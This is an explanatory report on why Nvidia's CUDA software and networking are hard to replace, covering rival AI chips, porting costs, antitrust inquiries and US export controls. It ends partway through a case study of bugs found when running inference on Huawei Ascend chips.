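# Why Nvidia's software and networking are hard to replace, and what that means for AI chip export controls

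## AI chips, their software and the networks that join them

Nvidia, an American chip designer, supplies more of the world's AI computing power than all its competitors combined. It owes this position to its chips, to CUDA (the software platform programmers use to run code on those chips), and to the networks and management tools that let thousands of chips work on a single job. The US government has restricted exports of Nvidia's most powerful chips to China since 2022. Huawei and other Chinese companies have been developing replacements for the chips, the software and the networks. Google, Amazon and AMD have done the same for commercial reasons.

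An accelerator is a chip that specialises in the arithmetic of AI models. Nearly all of that arithmetic is matrix multiplication. A model's parameters are numbers arranged in large tables, or matrices, and the chip multiplies each input by one table after another. An ordinary processor does a modest number of calculations at a time, whereas an accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel, and very fast memory to keep them supplied with data. Nvidia's accelerators are GPUs (graphics processing units), which the company first sold for video games. Google calls its accelerators TPUs, and Huawei calls its Ascend chips NPUs.

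Makers rate an accelerator by its peak speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is one addition or multiplication. A TFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP/s. The figures below come from *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), which treated the B200 as the leading Western chip and the Ascend 910C as the leading Chinese one as of July 2025.

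| Chip | Release | Peak speed, 16-bit numbers (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Bandwidth to other chips (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 80 | 3,300 | 900 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 192 | 8,000 | 1,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 752 | 128 | 3,200 | 540 |

### Training, inference and the need for many chips

Training sets a model's parameters. The chips run a batch of text through the model, measure the error in its predictions, calculate how much each parameter contributed to that error, and adjust all the parameters slightly. They repeat this many thousands of times. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. The chips compute each answer, and the parameters stay fixed.

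Training and inference both take a great deal of hardware. *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s in 2025, with roughly half used for inference and half for research and training. But training is much harder to spread over many chips. Each training step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so the chips must keep exchanging results, and one slow chip can hold up the rest. In inference, requests from different users are independent, so an operator can send them to separate small groups of chips. This is one reason many Chinese teams, as Blablová and Rahman describe, ran inference on Ascend chips and saved their scarce Nvidia GPUs for large training runs.

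A large model needs many chips because it does not fit on one. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 GB and needs eleven B200s just to store it. Training also requires the chips to store an error signal and some running averages for every parameter. A common recipe uses about 16 bytes per parameter in all, which comes to 16,000 GB, or 84 B200s.

Finishing a training run in a reasonable time requires far more chips. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with a million H100s could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Each run would therefore use roughly tens of thousands of chips.

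### From model code to silicon

Researchers write their models in a framework, usually PyTorch, an open-source Python package. When a line of PyTorch code multiplies two matrices, the framework passes the operation to a library, a collection of ready-made routines for one maker's hardware, such as Nvidia's cuBLAS. The library picks a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on the accelerator. It usually has many kernels for the same operation because a kernel that is fast for one shape of matrix can be slow for another. A compiler translates the kernel's source code into machine instructions for a particular chip. The driver, the software through which the operating system controls the hardware, then sends those instructions to the chip.

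Nvidia's CUDA covers nearly everything below frameworks such as PyTorch: the language for writing kernels, the compiler, the libraries, and the runtime that manages memory and queues work. Huawei's counterpart is CANN. García-Herrero and Martens (2026) point out in *Stack battles*, an analysis for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, that most AI developers write in PyTorch and not directly in CUDA. They still depend on CUDA because their PyTorch code calls kernels that other people wrote in it.

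Two kinds of network join the chips. A scale-up network connects a limited group of chips with links so fast that the group works almost as one chip. Nvidia's scale-up network is NVLink, which usually connects a rack of 72 GPUs in the Blackwell generation (the B200 and its relatives). A scale-out network connects many such groups into a cluster over slower InfiniBand or Ethernet links. According to Epoch AI's analysis of Nvidia's accounts, networking has brought in 15 to 20% of the company's data-centre revenue in recent years.

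### How much useful work a cluster does

No cluster runs at its peak speed. Arithmetic units sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips, and a kernel poorly suited to the chip leaves some of them unused. Engineers measure this with model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of a chip's theoretical peak arithmetic that goes into the model's own calculations. If a chip with a peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s performs 400 TFLOP/s of the arithmetic the model requires, its MFU is 40%. MFU excludes calculations that the software repeats to save memory.

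Clusters also stop altogether when parts fail and engineers have to restart the job. Taking both losses into account gives

$$\text{useful compute} = \text{number of chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{MFU} \times \text{share of time working} \times \text{duration}$$

Take 10,000 H100s over 90 days, which is 7.776 million seconds, and assume an MFU of 40% and a cluster that works 90% of the time:

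$$10{,}000 \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.40 \times 0.90 \times (7.776 \times 10^{6}) \approx 2.8 \times 10^{25} \text{ operations}$$

A single H100 at the same MFU, running without a break, would need about 2,200 years for this.

If the same number of Ascend 910Cs replaced the H100s, and weaker software and networking lowered the MFU to 30% and the working time to 80%, the total would fall by half, to about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. (These percentages are illustrative, not measurements of either company's clusters.) The Ascend's lower peak speed alone would reduce the total by 24%, and the poorer utilization and working time would reduce what remains by a third. Huawei's customer could make up the difference by using about 19,700 chips instead of 10,000, provided that it could get them and that the bigger cluster ran as efficiently as the smaller one, which is optimistic. More chips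 can therefore partly substitute for better software and networking, and vice versa, which matters a good deal when a government is trying to limit the number of chips.

Measurements of the gap are harder to find than peak speeds. Blablová and Rahman cite trials by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which the H100 reached 700 to 750 TFLOP/s on plain matrix multiplication, roughly 70 to 75% of its peak. The MFU of a whole model will normally be lower, because plain matrix multiplication is the easiest operation. For the 910C, they rely on a test by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, which found about 60% of the H100's performance. From this they estimate a speed of 593 TFLOP/s, or about 80% of the 910C's peak. The 80% figure is probably too high, because 593 TFLOP/s is 60% of the H100's theoretical speed rather than the speed it reached in the trials. Using the trial speeds would give 420 to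 450 TFLOP/s, which is less than 60% of the 910C's peak.

### The rival chips and Nvidia's share

Because chips differ so much in computing power, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This calculation leaves out MFU, and Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ from the specification. The H100-equivalent figure for a chip with poor software will overstate the work it can do.

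The main alternatives to Nvidia are these, with Epoch AI's estimates of scale except where a company has published its own number:

| Chip | Designer | Who can get it | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend | Huawei | In practice, Chinese customers | About 800,000 chips in 2025, or 530,000 H100-equivalents |
| Siyuan 590 | Cambricon, of Beijing | Chinese customers, at first mainly one large buyer | About 110,000 chips in 2025, or some 29,000 H100-equivalents |
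| TPU | Google | Google itself, its cloud customers and, since 2026, some outside buyers | Almost 4 million H100-equivalents in Google's own hands |
| Trainium | Amazon | Amazon itself and its cloud customers, above all Anthropic | Over 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026 (Amazon's figure), or some 930,000 H100-equivalents |
| Instinct | AMD | Any buyer that the export rules allow; Meta and Microsoft have taken most | Over $5 billion of sales in 2024 (AMD's figure) |

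The entry for Huawei's customers is partly an inference, because Epoch AI (2026) assigns all Ascend chips to Chinese customers on the grounds that it has no evidence of significant sales abroad. The number of chips is also disputed. The US Commerce Department put it at only 200,000 for 2025, a quarter of the estimate in the table. Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips that China can make entirely domestically, since Huawei had relied on imported memory and on processor dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. If so, the gap between the two figures would give some indication of how much of Huawei's output depended on foreign parts.

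AMD is the only company in the table that, like Nvidia, sells general-purpose AI chips on the open market, but it is far smaller. Nvidia took in about $102 billion from AI computing hardware and related products in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, roughly 20 times AMD's sales of Instinct chips in 2024.

For years, outside companies could use Google's TPUs only by renting them from its cloud. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Google had begun to sell them for customers' own sites, though it still kept most of them for itself. Meta has some in its data centres, according to the Tom's Hardware headline *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Oracle plans to rent them out from 2027, which Hale (2026), in *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute*, calls the first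 time that a rival cloud will offer them. Epoch AI thinks that other designs, including Microsoft's Maia, Meta's MTIA and the chips of the start-up Cerebras, together make up less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power.

García-Herrero and Martens estimated in June 2026 that Nvidia accounted for roughly half of all installed AI chips and as much as two thirds of installed computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Production*, which draws on the same body of estimates, puts Nvidia's share of capacity at "over 60%". *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google*, a Hindustan Times explainer from November 2026, reports that Nvidia supplies about three fifths of AI computing power.

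JPMorgan and DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, both forecast a smaller share for Nvidia. JPMorgan expects Nvidia to have 39% of future computing agreements with the leading AI developers, down from more than 80% in 2023–2025, according to a report summarised in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*. DIGITIMES expects Nvidia to make 33.1% of the accelerators shipped in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*, a news report of December 2026. Neither number is comparable with the two thirds above. JPMorgan's covers only a handful of very large customers, and DIGITIMES counts chips regardless of their computing power, which lowers Nvidia's share because its chips are faster than average. DIGITIMES also expects Nvidia's own shipments to grow by 11.7% in 2027, but its share to fall because the whole market grows by 64.6%. Much of that growth is in Google's and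 Amazon's chips, which are not Chinese products.

### The question of the export controls

The United States requires a licence to supply the most powerful AI chips to China and certain other destinations. These export controls are meant to limit the computing power that Chinese companies, and through them the Chinese armed forces, can use for advanced AI.

Export controls on AI chips work only as long as China cannot replace the chips it is denied. If Huawei matched Nvidia's peak speed but not its software or its network, a cluster of Huawei's chips would still do less useful work, so the controls would still have an effect even if a comparison of individual chips suggested otherwise. But the controls may also help Huawei improve. García-Herrero and Martens argue that the controls, combined with Beijing's subsidies and procurement preferences, have given Huawei a captive market, and Nvidia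 has largely conceded that market. Programmers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips have a reason to write for Huawei's CANN software, report its faults and fill its gaps, which they lacked when Nvidia's CUDA was available. It is unclear whether the difficulty of copying Nvidia's software and network will make the controls last longer, or whether the controls will give rivals the users they need to copy them.

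## How CUDA ties AI software to Nvidia's chips

In PyTorch, the line `y = x @ w` multiplies the matrix x by the matrix w, whether the chip is an Nvidia GPU, an AMD GPU, a TPU or an Ascend. The underlying software that runs that line differs for each make of chip, and Nvidia's is the most complete.

### One matrix multiplication, from Python to the chip

PyTorch first passes the multiplication to its dispatcher, which works like a table with a row for every operation and a column for every kind of chip. The dispatcher checks which chip holds x and w and calls the function in the matching cell. The dispatcher is open source and neutral between chipmakers, but each maker has to fill in its own column, which is a lot of work. *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023), a study of how well AI software moves between chips, counted 2,898 functions in PyTorch, though many share the same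 underlying operations. If a cell is empty, the program stops with an error or runs the operation on the ordinary processor, which is slow. Huawei fills in its column with an add-on called torch_npu. According to *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* (McMahon, 2025), torch_npu is not part of PyTorch's main code, so PyTorch's automatic tests do not check whether a change to PyTorch breaks it.

On an Nvidia GPU, the function in the cell calls cuBLAS, which picks a kernel based on the matrix shapes, number format and chip generation. Nvidia does not publish the source code of cuBLAS. A rival has to write its own kernels, time them on its own chips and develop its own rules for choosing among them.

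A fast kernel keeps the arithmetic units supplied with data, which is difficult. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes about 1.1 trillion operations, which an H100 at peak speed would finish in 1.1 milliseconds. But if the kernel fetched two numbers from main memory for every multiplication, it would move 2.2 TB of data, which the H100's memory would take about 670 milliseconds to deliver. Kernels therefore copy blocks of each matrix, called tiles, into a small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units and use each number many times before discarding it. If each pair of tiles contributes to a block of 128 × 128 results, the traffic falls by a factor of 128, to about 17 GB, and a cache on the chip can supply most of that.

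The best tile size depends on the chip. Each core has 228 KB of fast memory on Nvidia's H100 and 64 KB on AMD's MI300X. A kernel written for the H100 might keep four pairs of tiles in a core's fast memory at 48 KB a pair, or 192 KB in all. Only one of those pairs would fit in the fast memory of an MI300X core.

The H100 kernel holds several pairs of tiles because the chip has a separate unit that copies in the next tiles while the arithmetic units work on the current ones. These asynchronous copies reduce the time the arithmetic units spend waiting for data from main memory. But the programmer has to start each copy early enough and make the program wait for it at the right point, using instructions that exist only on Nvidia's chips. Chips also need different memory layouts. Huawei's matrix units work on blocks of 16 × 16 numbers, so a matrix stored row by row must be rearranged as it is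 loaded.

Number formats can cause errors that are harder to notice. The H100 can multiply 8-bit floating-point numbers, which take up half the memory of 16-bit ones. The Ascend 910C cannot, so engineers have to convert a model in that format before the chip can run it. AMD's MI300X has an 8-bit floating-point format, but the same eight bits represent half the value they do on the H100. Software that copies the numbers across without correcting for this will run normally but give wrong answers.

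Nvidia's compiler turns the kernel into PTX, an intermediate language, and Nvidia's driver translates PTX into machine instructions for the GPU in use. This extra stage lets programs compiled years ago run on new Nvidia GPUs. Other makers' drivers do not accept PTX.

Huawei has a counterpart for each layer. The middle columns of this table largely follow a comparison in *MindVL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), in which Huawei engineers describe training a model for images and text on Ascend chips.

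| Layer | Nvidia | Huawei | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model code | PyTorch | PyTorch with torch_npu | Nearly everything, unless the code calls Nvidia-only kernels |
| Library of ready-made operations | cuBLAS, cuDNN | aclNN | What each operation does, but not its code |
| Templates for fast kernels | CUTLASS | Ascend C, high-level interface | The algorithm, but not tile sizes or layout |
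| Kernel language | CUDA C++ | Ascend C, low-level interface | The algorithm |
| Collective communication | NCCL | HCCL | The names and meaning of the exchanges |
| Runtime and driver | Nvidia's own | Huawei's own | Nothing |

### When the model code itself depends on CUDA

Attention is the operation by which a language model relates each token (a word or part of a word) to the others. The model computes three matrices Q, K and V from the text, with one row per token and d columns, and combines them:

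$$\text{attention} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The product of Q and K is a table of scores, one for each pair of tokens, and the softmax turns each row into weights that add up to one. PyTorch can do this with ordinary, portable operations. But for a text of 8,192 tokens, the table has 67 million entries, and the chip has to write it to main memory and read it back between operations.

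FlashAttention, released in 2022 by researchers at Stanford University and the University at Buffalo, does the whole attention calculation in a single CUDA kernel. It works through the scores tile by tile, keeps a running maximum and a running total for each row, and corrects its earlier results as these change, so it never has to store the full table of scores in main memory. Developers liked its speed and called it directly from their models, which made those models dependent on a kernel written for Nvidia's GPUs.

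Such kernels need redesigning to run fast even on a new generation of Nvidia's own chips. The 2024 paper FlashAttention-3 reported that the previous version, FlashAttention-2, reached only 35% of the H100's peak speed. Redesigning it around the H100's asynchronous copies raised that to up to 75%. An engineer who translates a kernel faithfully for another maker's chip should therefore expect it to work but run slowly until it is redesigned for that chip.

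Chen and colleagues ran into both problems. They report that they could not directly use FlashAttention on Ascend chips, nor Megatron-LM and Transformer Engine, two of Nvidia's packages for training large models. They replaced the attention calls with Huawei's attention kernel. They also found that convolutions, which are common in image models, ran inefficiently in version 8.0 of CANN, so they rewrote them as matrix multiplications and changed the tool that converts saved models accordingly. In their account, CANN has the core functions but lacks many rarely used operations, third-party tools and community resources. This admission is fairly credible because all of the researchers work for Huawei.

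### Why the numbers come out slightly different

A computer rounds its result after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, whole numbers just above 256 come in steps of two. Adding 1 to 256 and then adding another 1 therefore gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Kernels usually keep their running totals in 32 bits, which makes the errors much smaller but does not remove them. The tile size affects the order in which a kernel adds its products, so two chips whose kernels use different tile sizes can give slightly different answers even when both work correctly.

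These differences grow during training because each step builds on the last, so two runs from the same starting point can end up with quite different parameters. The two models are usually about equally good.

The hard part of porting software from CUDA is checking that the port is correct. Rounding can make a correct port's results differ slightly from the original's, so engineers have to distinguish these differences from real faults, such as a kernel that mishandles the last few values in a tile. Rounding errors are mostly random and partly cancel out, but a faulty kernel may push every update slightly in the same direction. The effect could become visible only weeks into a training run, after the company has spent millions of dollars on it. Reinforcement learning is even more sensitive to small numerical differences, because one program generates the model's answers and another calculates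 the updates from them. If the two programs run different kernels and assign different probabilities to the same token, the updates will be slightly wrong.

Chen and colleagues checked their Ascend software in stages. They fed hundreds of identical inputs through it and through a reference version, and the average error stayed within 0.005. They then trained models with several packages, including some from the Nvidia ecosystem, and the models' error fell along very similar curves. The finished models' benchmark scores were within 1.5 points of those from one such package. This is good evidence that small differences need not matter, but it does not cover the hardest case, the largest training runs, which start with untrained models and use tens of trillions of tokens. Chen and colleagues started with language models that other companies had already trained, and used at most 447 billion tokens.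 The two curves that match most closely, and almost coincide, come from packages that Huawei itself developed.

### A measurement from 2023

Mince and colleagues tried to measure portability. They sampled functions from three frameworks, PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow and JAX. Each framework's sample had the 20 most used functions and 50 others drawn from across the range of popularity, with some substitutions and exclusions. They then ran the frameworks' own tests for these functions on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a third-generation Google TPU.

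| Framework | Passed every test on the GPU | Passed every test on the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 92% | 57% |
| TensorFlow | 78% | 71% |
| JAX | 98% | 97% |

Among PyTorch's 20 most used functions, 46% failed at least partly on the TPU, about the same as the 44% in the whole sample. Of the 43 PyTorch functions that could be timed on both chips, 81% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. Sorting slowed the most, from 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU to 948 on the TPU. Some of these measurements probably overstate the slowdown in practice, because TPU software compiles an operation the first time it runs, and the study averaged only three runs. A training job would compile the operation once and then repeat it millions of times.

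Google designed JAX with TPUs in mind, and 92% of its functions ran faster on the TPU, but JAX also had the best pass rate on Nvidia's GPU. JAX breaks every function down into a fairly small set of basic operations and leaves the rest to a compiler. PyTorch's developers originally relied on a separate hand-written kernel for each operation on each chip. PyTorch's poor result on the TPU therefore came largely from how its developers had built it and where they had tested it, since other developers had already shown that a portable framework was possible.

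These percentages are out of date because the study used PyTorch 1.12, from 2022. In 2023, PyTorch 2.0 added a compiler and a scheme for reducing more than 2,000 operations to about 250, which leaves rival chipmakers with fewer operations to support. Google also has more reason than before to make PyTorch work well on its TPUs, because it now sells them to outside companies. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on current versions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

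### How CUDA gathered its users

Each user of CUDA makes it more useful to the others, so a rival could not replace it just by hiring enough engineers to close the technical gap.

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, when few people used GPUs for anything but graphics. According to McMahon, programmers would not write software for chips that nobody had, and customers would not buy chips that had no software. Nvidia overcame this problem because CUDA ran on its gaming cards, which many people already owned. It gave the software away but kept the source code closed, started a developer conference, and sent engineers to help scientists rewrite their programs. In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto used CUDA on two gaming cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off the boom in deep learning. Nvidia then added libraries such as cuDNN, which has ready-made kernels for neural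 networks.

A student can learn CUDA from courses and textbooks on an ordinary gaming PC, so employers can hire people who know it. PyTorch's developers test new features on Nvidia's GPUs first, and the standard installation of PyTorch on Linux comes set up for them. When a laboratory publishes a new model, the code normally works on Nvidia's chips that day because the laboratory developed it on them, but users of other chips may have to wait. More users also find more bugs, and their questions and answers stay online for others to find. Nvidia pays for a good deal of this. *France wants to take action against Nvidia's AI dominance*, published by heise online, put the company's 2024 workforce at around 30,000 and reported that more than half develop software.

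McMahon quotes a post from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, that shows what working without CUDA can be like. An intern whose company was short of computing power had to train models on Huawei's Ascend 910B for six months. When something went wrong, the intern could rarely find a solution online, and some problems required help from Huawei's own engineers. Other users upvoted the post 426 times. It is a single anecdote from February 2025, and people who have no trouble with their chips seldom write about it. The intern also published the lessons so that later users could find them, which is one way the problem can shrink.

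Nvidia's chips are also no longer the only ones with software support on the day a new model is released. DeepSeek now designs its models to run on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, according to Bruegel's *Stack battles*, and Huawei had software ready for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the day of its release in September 2025. Huawei's engineers can prepare for a famous model in advance, but this approach helps less with the thousands of obscure models and research programs whose developers have only tried them on Nvidia GPUs.

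### Why OpenCL, oneAPI and early ROCm did not break the tie

OpenCL, an open standard for programming all kinds of processors, appeared in 2008 with support from Apple, AMD, Intel and Nvidia. A kernel in OpenCL could run on any of their chips, but it needed different tile sizes and memory handling on each to run fast, so programmers kept several versions. The standard changed slowly because many companies had to agree on it, and chipmakers were slow to adopt new versions. Nvidia supported little beyond version 1.2 until 2021. Most importantly, OpenCL had no equivalent of cuDNN when researchers were writing the first deep-learning frameworks, and they chose CUDA. Apple declared OpenCL obsolete on its own computers in 2018.

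Intel's oneAPI, which reached version 1.0 in 2020, had better libraries and a more modern language, SYCL, but few AI developers had an Intel data-centre GPU to use it on. Intel soon stopped selling the main one, Ponte Vecchio. Gaudi, the other AI accelerator that Intel was promoting, came from an acquisition and used separate software, so developers could not program it with oneAPI.

AMD took a more direct route with ROCm, launched in 2016. ROCm's programming language, HIP, imitates CUDA so closely that a tool can convert much of a program by renaming functions. The early versions supported few of AMD's consumer cards, ran mainly on Linux and dropped older cards after a few years, so AMD lacked the students and hobbyists who had spread CUDA. PyTorch did not offer a ready-made ROCm version until 2021. Converted code could also be slow or faulty. In December 2024 SemiAnalysis reported finding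 many software bugs in its tests of AMD's MI300X but no Nvidia-specific bugs on the H100 and H200.

OpenCL was portable but lacked good libraries. oneAPI had libraries but no large base of AI chips to run them on. ROCm had a language nearly identical to CUDA's, but for years it wasn't tested enough. Huawei has a captive market, which all three lacked.

### What the CUDA licence forbids

CUDA is free to use, but the licence for CUDA 12, released in December 2022, allows developers to use the toolkit only to make applications for systems with Nvidia GPUs. It also forbids them to decompile or reverse-engineer the toolkit's output to translate it for another company's hardware.

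This second clause concerns only compiled programs, and therefore tools such as ZLUDA, which runs existing CUDA applications on other makers' GPUs. It does not stop programmers from rewriting or recompiling their own source code for AMD or Huawei chips. The clause may be partly unenforceable in the European Union, because a 2009 directive permits decompilation where a developer needs it to make programs work together, and voids contract terms that forbid this. For a large AI company, which has its own source code, the licence is probably a minor obstacle compared with the work of tuning kernels. It matters more to a customer who has only the compiled version of somebody else's program.

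### Competition authorities and the purchase of Hugging Face

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, has examined CUDA most directly. Its *Opinion 24-A-05* (2024), on competition in generative AI as a whole, expressed concern about the industry's reliance on CUDA, which it called the only software fully compatible with the GPUs that AI needs. SiliconANGLE (2024) quotes the authority as finding "potential risks" of price fixing, production restrictions, unfair contract terms and discrimination. An opinion of this kind surveys a market and does not decide whether a company broke the law, so Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, goes too far in presenting this as a conclusion that Nvidia is likely abusing its dominance. According to heise online's *AI: French antitrust authority opens investigation against Nvidia*, the authority's president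 confirmed to Reuters a separate investigation of Nvidia that could lead to a fine.

Kirkwood lists inquiries into Nvidia in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, South Korea and China, as well as France, and judged in December 2025 that they had largely stalled. US officials looked into whether Nvidia makes it harder to switch suppliers and penalises buyers who do not use its chips exclusively. China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025, but it concerned the terms of Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. Even a ruling against CUDA would have limited effect, because a regulator could strike out a licence clause or forbid exclusive deals but could not supply the kernels that rival chips lack.

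In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face runs the main website where developers share AI models, and maintains Transformers, a widely used package for loading and running them. It has more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, according to Nvidia's announcement. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) explains that rival chip designers use the site to test and optimise models for their own hardware. They may now be less willing to rely on it.

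Nvidia has promised that nobody will need its chips to build on Hugging Face or deploy models through it. The promise does not cover which chips Hugging Face's engineers will support first or which will run a model fastest with the default settings. PyTorch does not require Nvidia's chips either, but its defaults have still helped Nvidia. But Nvidia could lose the developers it is paying for if it openly favours its own hardware. An investor quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) argued that neutrality keeps developers on Hugging Face.

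Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. Two people familiar with the matter said that the US Justice Department had asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, and that the department's wider investigation of Nvidia was continuing (*Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, Reuters via NDTV, October 2026).

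### When switching pays

A buyer's decision comes down to a short calculation. Suppose that a job costs K on Nvidia's chips. A rival charges a fraction p of Nvidia's price for an hour on one chip, and in that hour its chip does a fraction r of the useful work. The job then takes 1/r times as many chip-hours and costs K × p/r. If porting the software costs F, switching pays when

$$K\left(1 - \frac{p}{r}\right) > F$$

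If a rival's chip costs 60% as much as Nvidia's and delivers 70% of the speed (illustrative figures), the 40% discount shrinks to a saving of about 14% on the same work. That is $1.4 million on a $10 million job, enough to pay a few good engineers for a year, and $143 million on a $1 billion job. At these ratios, the buyer breaks even when the job costs seven times as much as porting the software.

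The saving depends heavily on r. It rises to 25% if the rival chip delivers 80% of Nvidia's speed and falls to zero at 60%. Better kernels raise r, but they cost money to develop, and new model designs need new kernels, so F is a recurring cost. Nvidia can also cut its price. In this example, a cut of about 14% would eliminate the saving and still leave Nvidia with a gross margin of about 71%, compared with about 75% in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025.

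This is why most of the companies that have chosen to move large amounts of work off Nvidia are giants such as Google, Amazon, Anthropic and Meta. They can spread F over billions of dollars of computing. Some also design their own chips, which lowers p because they don't pay another designer's margin.

If Nvidia's chips are banned, the buyer can no longer do the job for K, so the 14% saving is irrelevant. The buyer must instead decide whether the job is worth more than K × p/r + F, the full cost of doing it on the rival's chips. Suppose a Chinese company has a $10 million job and a porting cost of $5 million. If it could buy from Nvidia, switching would cost it an extra $3.6 million, so it would stay. Under a ban, it will port the software if the job is worth more than about $13.6 million to it, and otherwise it will give up the job, unless it can rent Nvidia's chips abroad or smuggle them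 in.

The ban therefore costs that company money, but it also brings the rival many small and medium-sized customers that would never have switched by choice. Their bug reports and kernels reduce F for the next customer and raise r for all customers. If the ban ended later, a company that had already ported its software could not recover F. On cost alone, it would return to Nvidia only if p had risen above r.

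## What it costs to move a working AI system to another chip

Companies seldom publish what it cost them to move software off Nvidia's chips. The most detailed public account of a move to Huawei's chips is *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026). Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, set up two inference workloads on one server with 16 Ascend 910 chips and recorded what went wrong.

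In the first workload, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash acted as an automated judge, scoring twenty other models' answers to questions about values and safety, with tens of thousands of prompts per model. The second workload was a model that answers questions about images, built by joining the image-reading part of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 to DeepSeek-V4-Flash through a small trained connector. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning its layers have many sub-networks ("experts") and send each token to only a few of them.

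Both workloads ran on vLLM, a widely used open-source program that queues requests to a model and calls the kernels that compute the responses. Huawei maintains a plugin, vLLM-Ascend, that replaces large parts of vLLM with versions for its own chips.

Yu had to split the image model over all 16 chips because it takes up about 540 GB and each chip has 64 GB of memory. Engineers usually divide each layer's matrices among several chips (tensor parallelism), but the design of this model's attention limited this to eight chips, and each would have needed 67.5 GB. Yu therefore put some of the layers on eight chips and the rest on the other eight (pipeline parallelism). The judge model used 8-bit numbers and took up only about 300 GB, so each group of eight chips could hold a complete copy.

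### Twelve patches and eight kinds of problem

Yu needed twelve patches to Huawei's plugin to get the two workloads running correctly. One patch stopped a crash at startup, when some chips looked for an attention weight that belonged to a layer stored on other chips. Another fixed a crash in the image model. The plugin set aside memory for the attention calculation only for models labelled as text-only, so the image model, which had a different label, started normally and then crashed on the first real request. A third enlarged a buffer between the two halves of the model. The plugin had sized the buffer for generating text, which handles few tokens at a time, so it was too small for reading in a long prompt.

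Yu sorts the problems into eight classes:

| Class | What happened | Workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Missing operations and features | Crashes at startup or on the first request | Twelve patches, applied at every start |
| Splitting a model over many chips | Mismatched data sizes and corrupted output | Fewer kinds of splitting, with two speed features off |
| Faults inside kernels | Chip errors under sustained load | Automatic restart |
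| Graph compilation (recording a series of kernels to replay it quickly) | Warnings of hangs and memory exhaustion | Running the image model's kernels one at a time |
| Advanced features | Settings that changed name between versions or had no effect | Leaving the features off |
| Speed and scaling | A low peak in throughput and a start that took minutes | Holding the load at the best measured level |
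| Monitoring and diagnosis | Error codes that did not identify the cause | Outside health checks and searches of the logs |
| Fragmentation | Behaviour that depended on exact versions, settings and patches | Fixing every version and recording every setting |

Several of these workarounds traded speed for correct or stable results. For the image model, Yu turned off sequence parallelism, which divides a text's tokens among the chips, because the plugin had divided one set of data this way while the image part supplied its data whole, so the sizes didn't match. Yu also turned off a kernel that combines expert routing with communication between chips, because the kernel needed a list of tokens that did not exist during the image model's startup test. For the judge, the safest configuration left out speculative decoding, in which a fast drafting step guesses the next token and the full model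 checks the guess. Yu does not say how much these choices slowed the models.

The chips also failed under sustained load. The program running the model crashed with an error code indicating that a kernel had tried to use a memory address outside the permitted range. Yu could not trace these faults because they arose inside compiled operations and appeared and disappeared as the load changed. Instead, a separate watchdog program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when it failed.

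The judge's total throughput peaked at about four concurrent streams of requests. With six, dozens of requests were waiting, each stream ran at about a fifth of its earlier speed, and total throughput fell. Each stream almost certainly carried many requests, since dozens were waiting with only six streams, so four streams does not mean four users. The fall is still a bad sign, because total throughput on a well-tuned server normally rises with the load and then levels off.

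### A bug that produced wrong answers and no error

The most instructive of Yu's bugs came from splitting the image model into two pipeline stages. DeepSeek-V4-Flash carries several parallel versions of each token's state through its layers. These versions, which Yu calls heads, hold different information, and the model should merge them only after the last layer.

Huawei's plugin merged the heads at the end of every stage. This was correct with a single stage, because the end of the stage was also the end of the model. With two stages, the plugin merged the heads halfway through the model, sent the result to the second group of chips and copied it there to restore the original number of heads.

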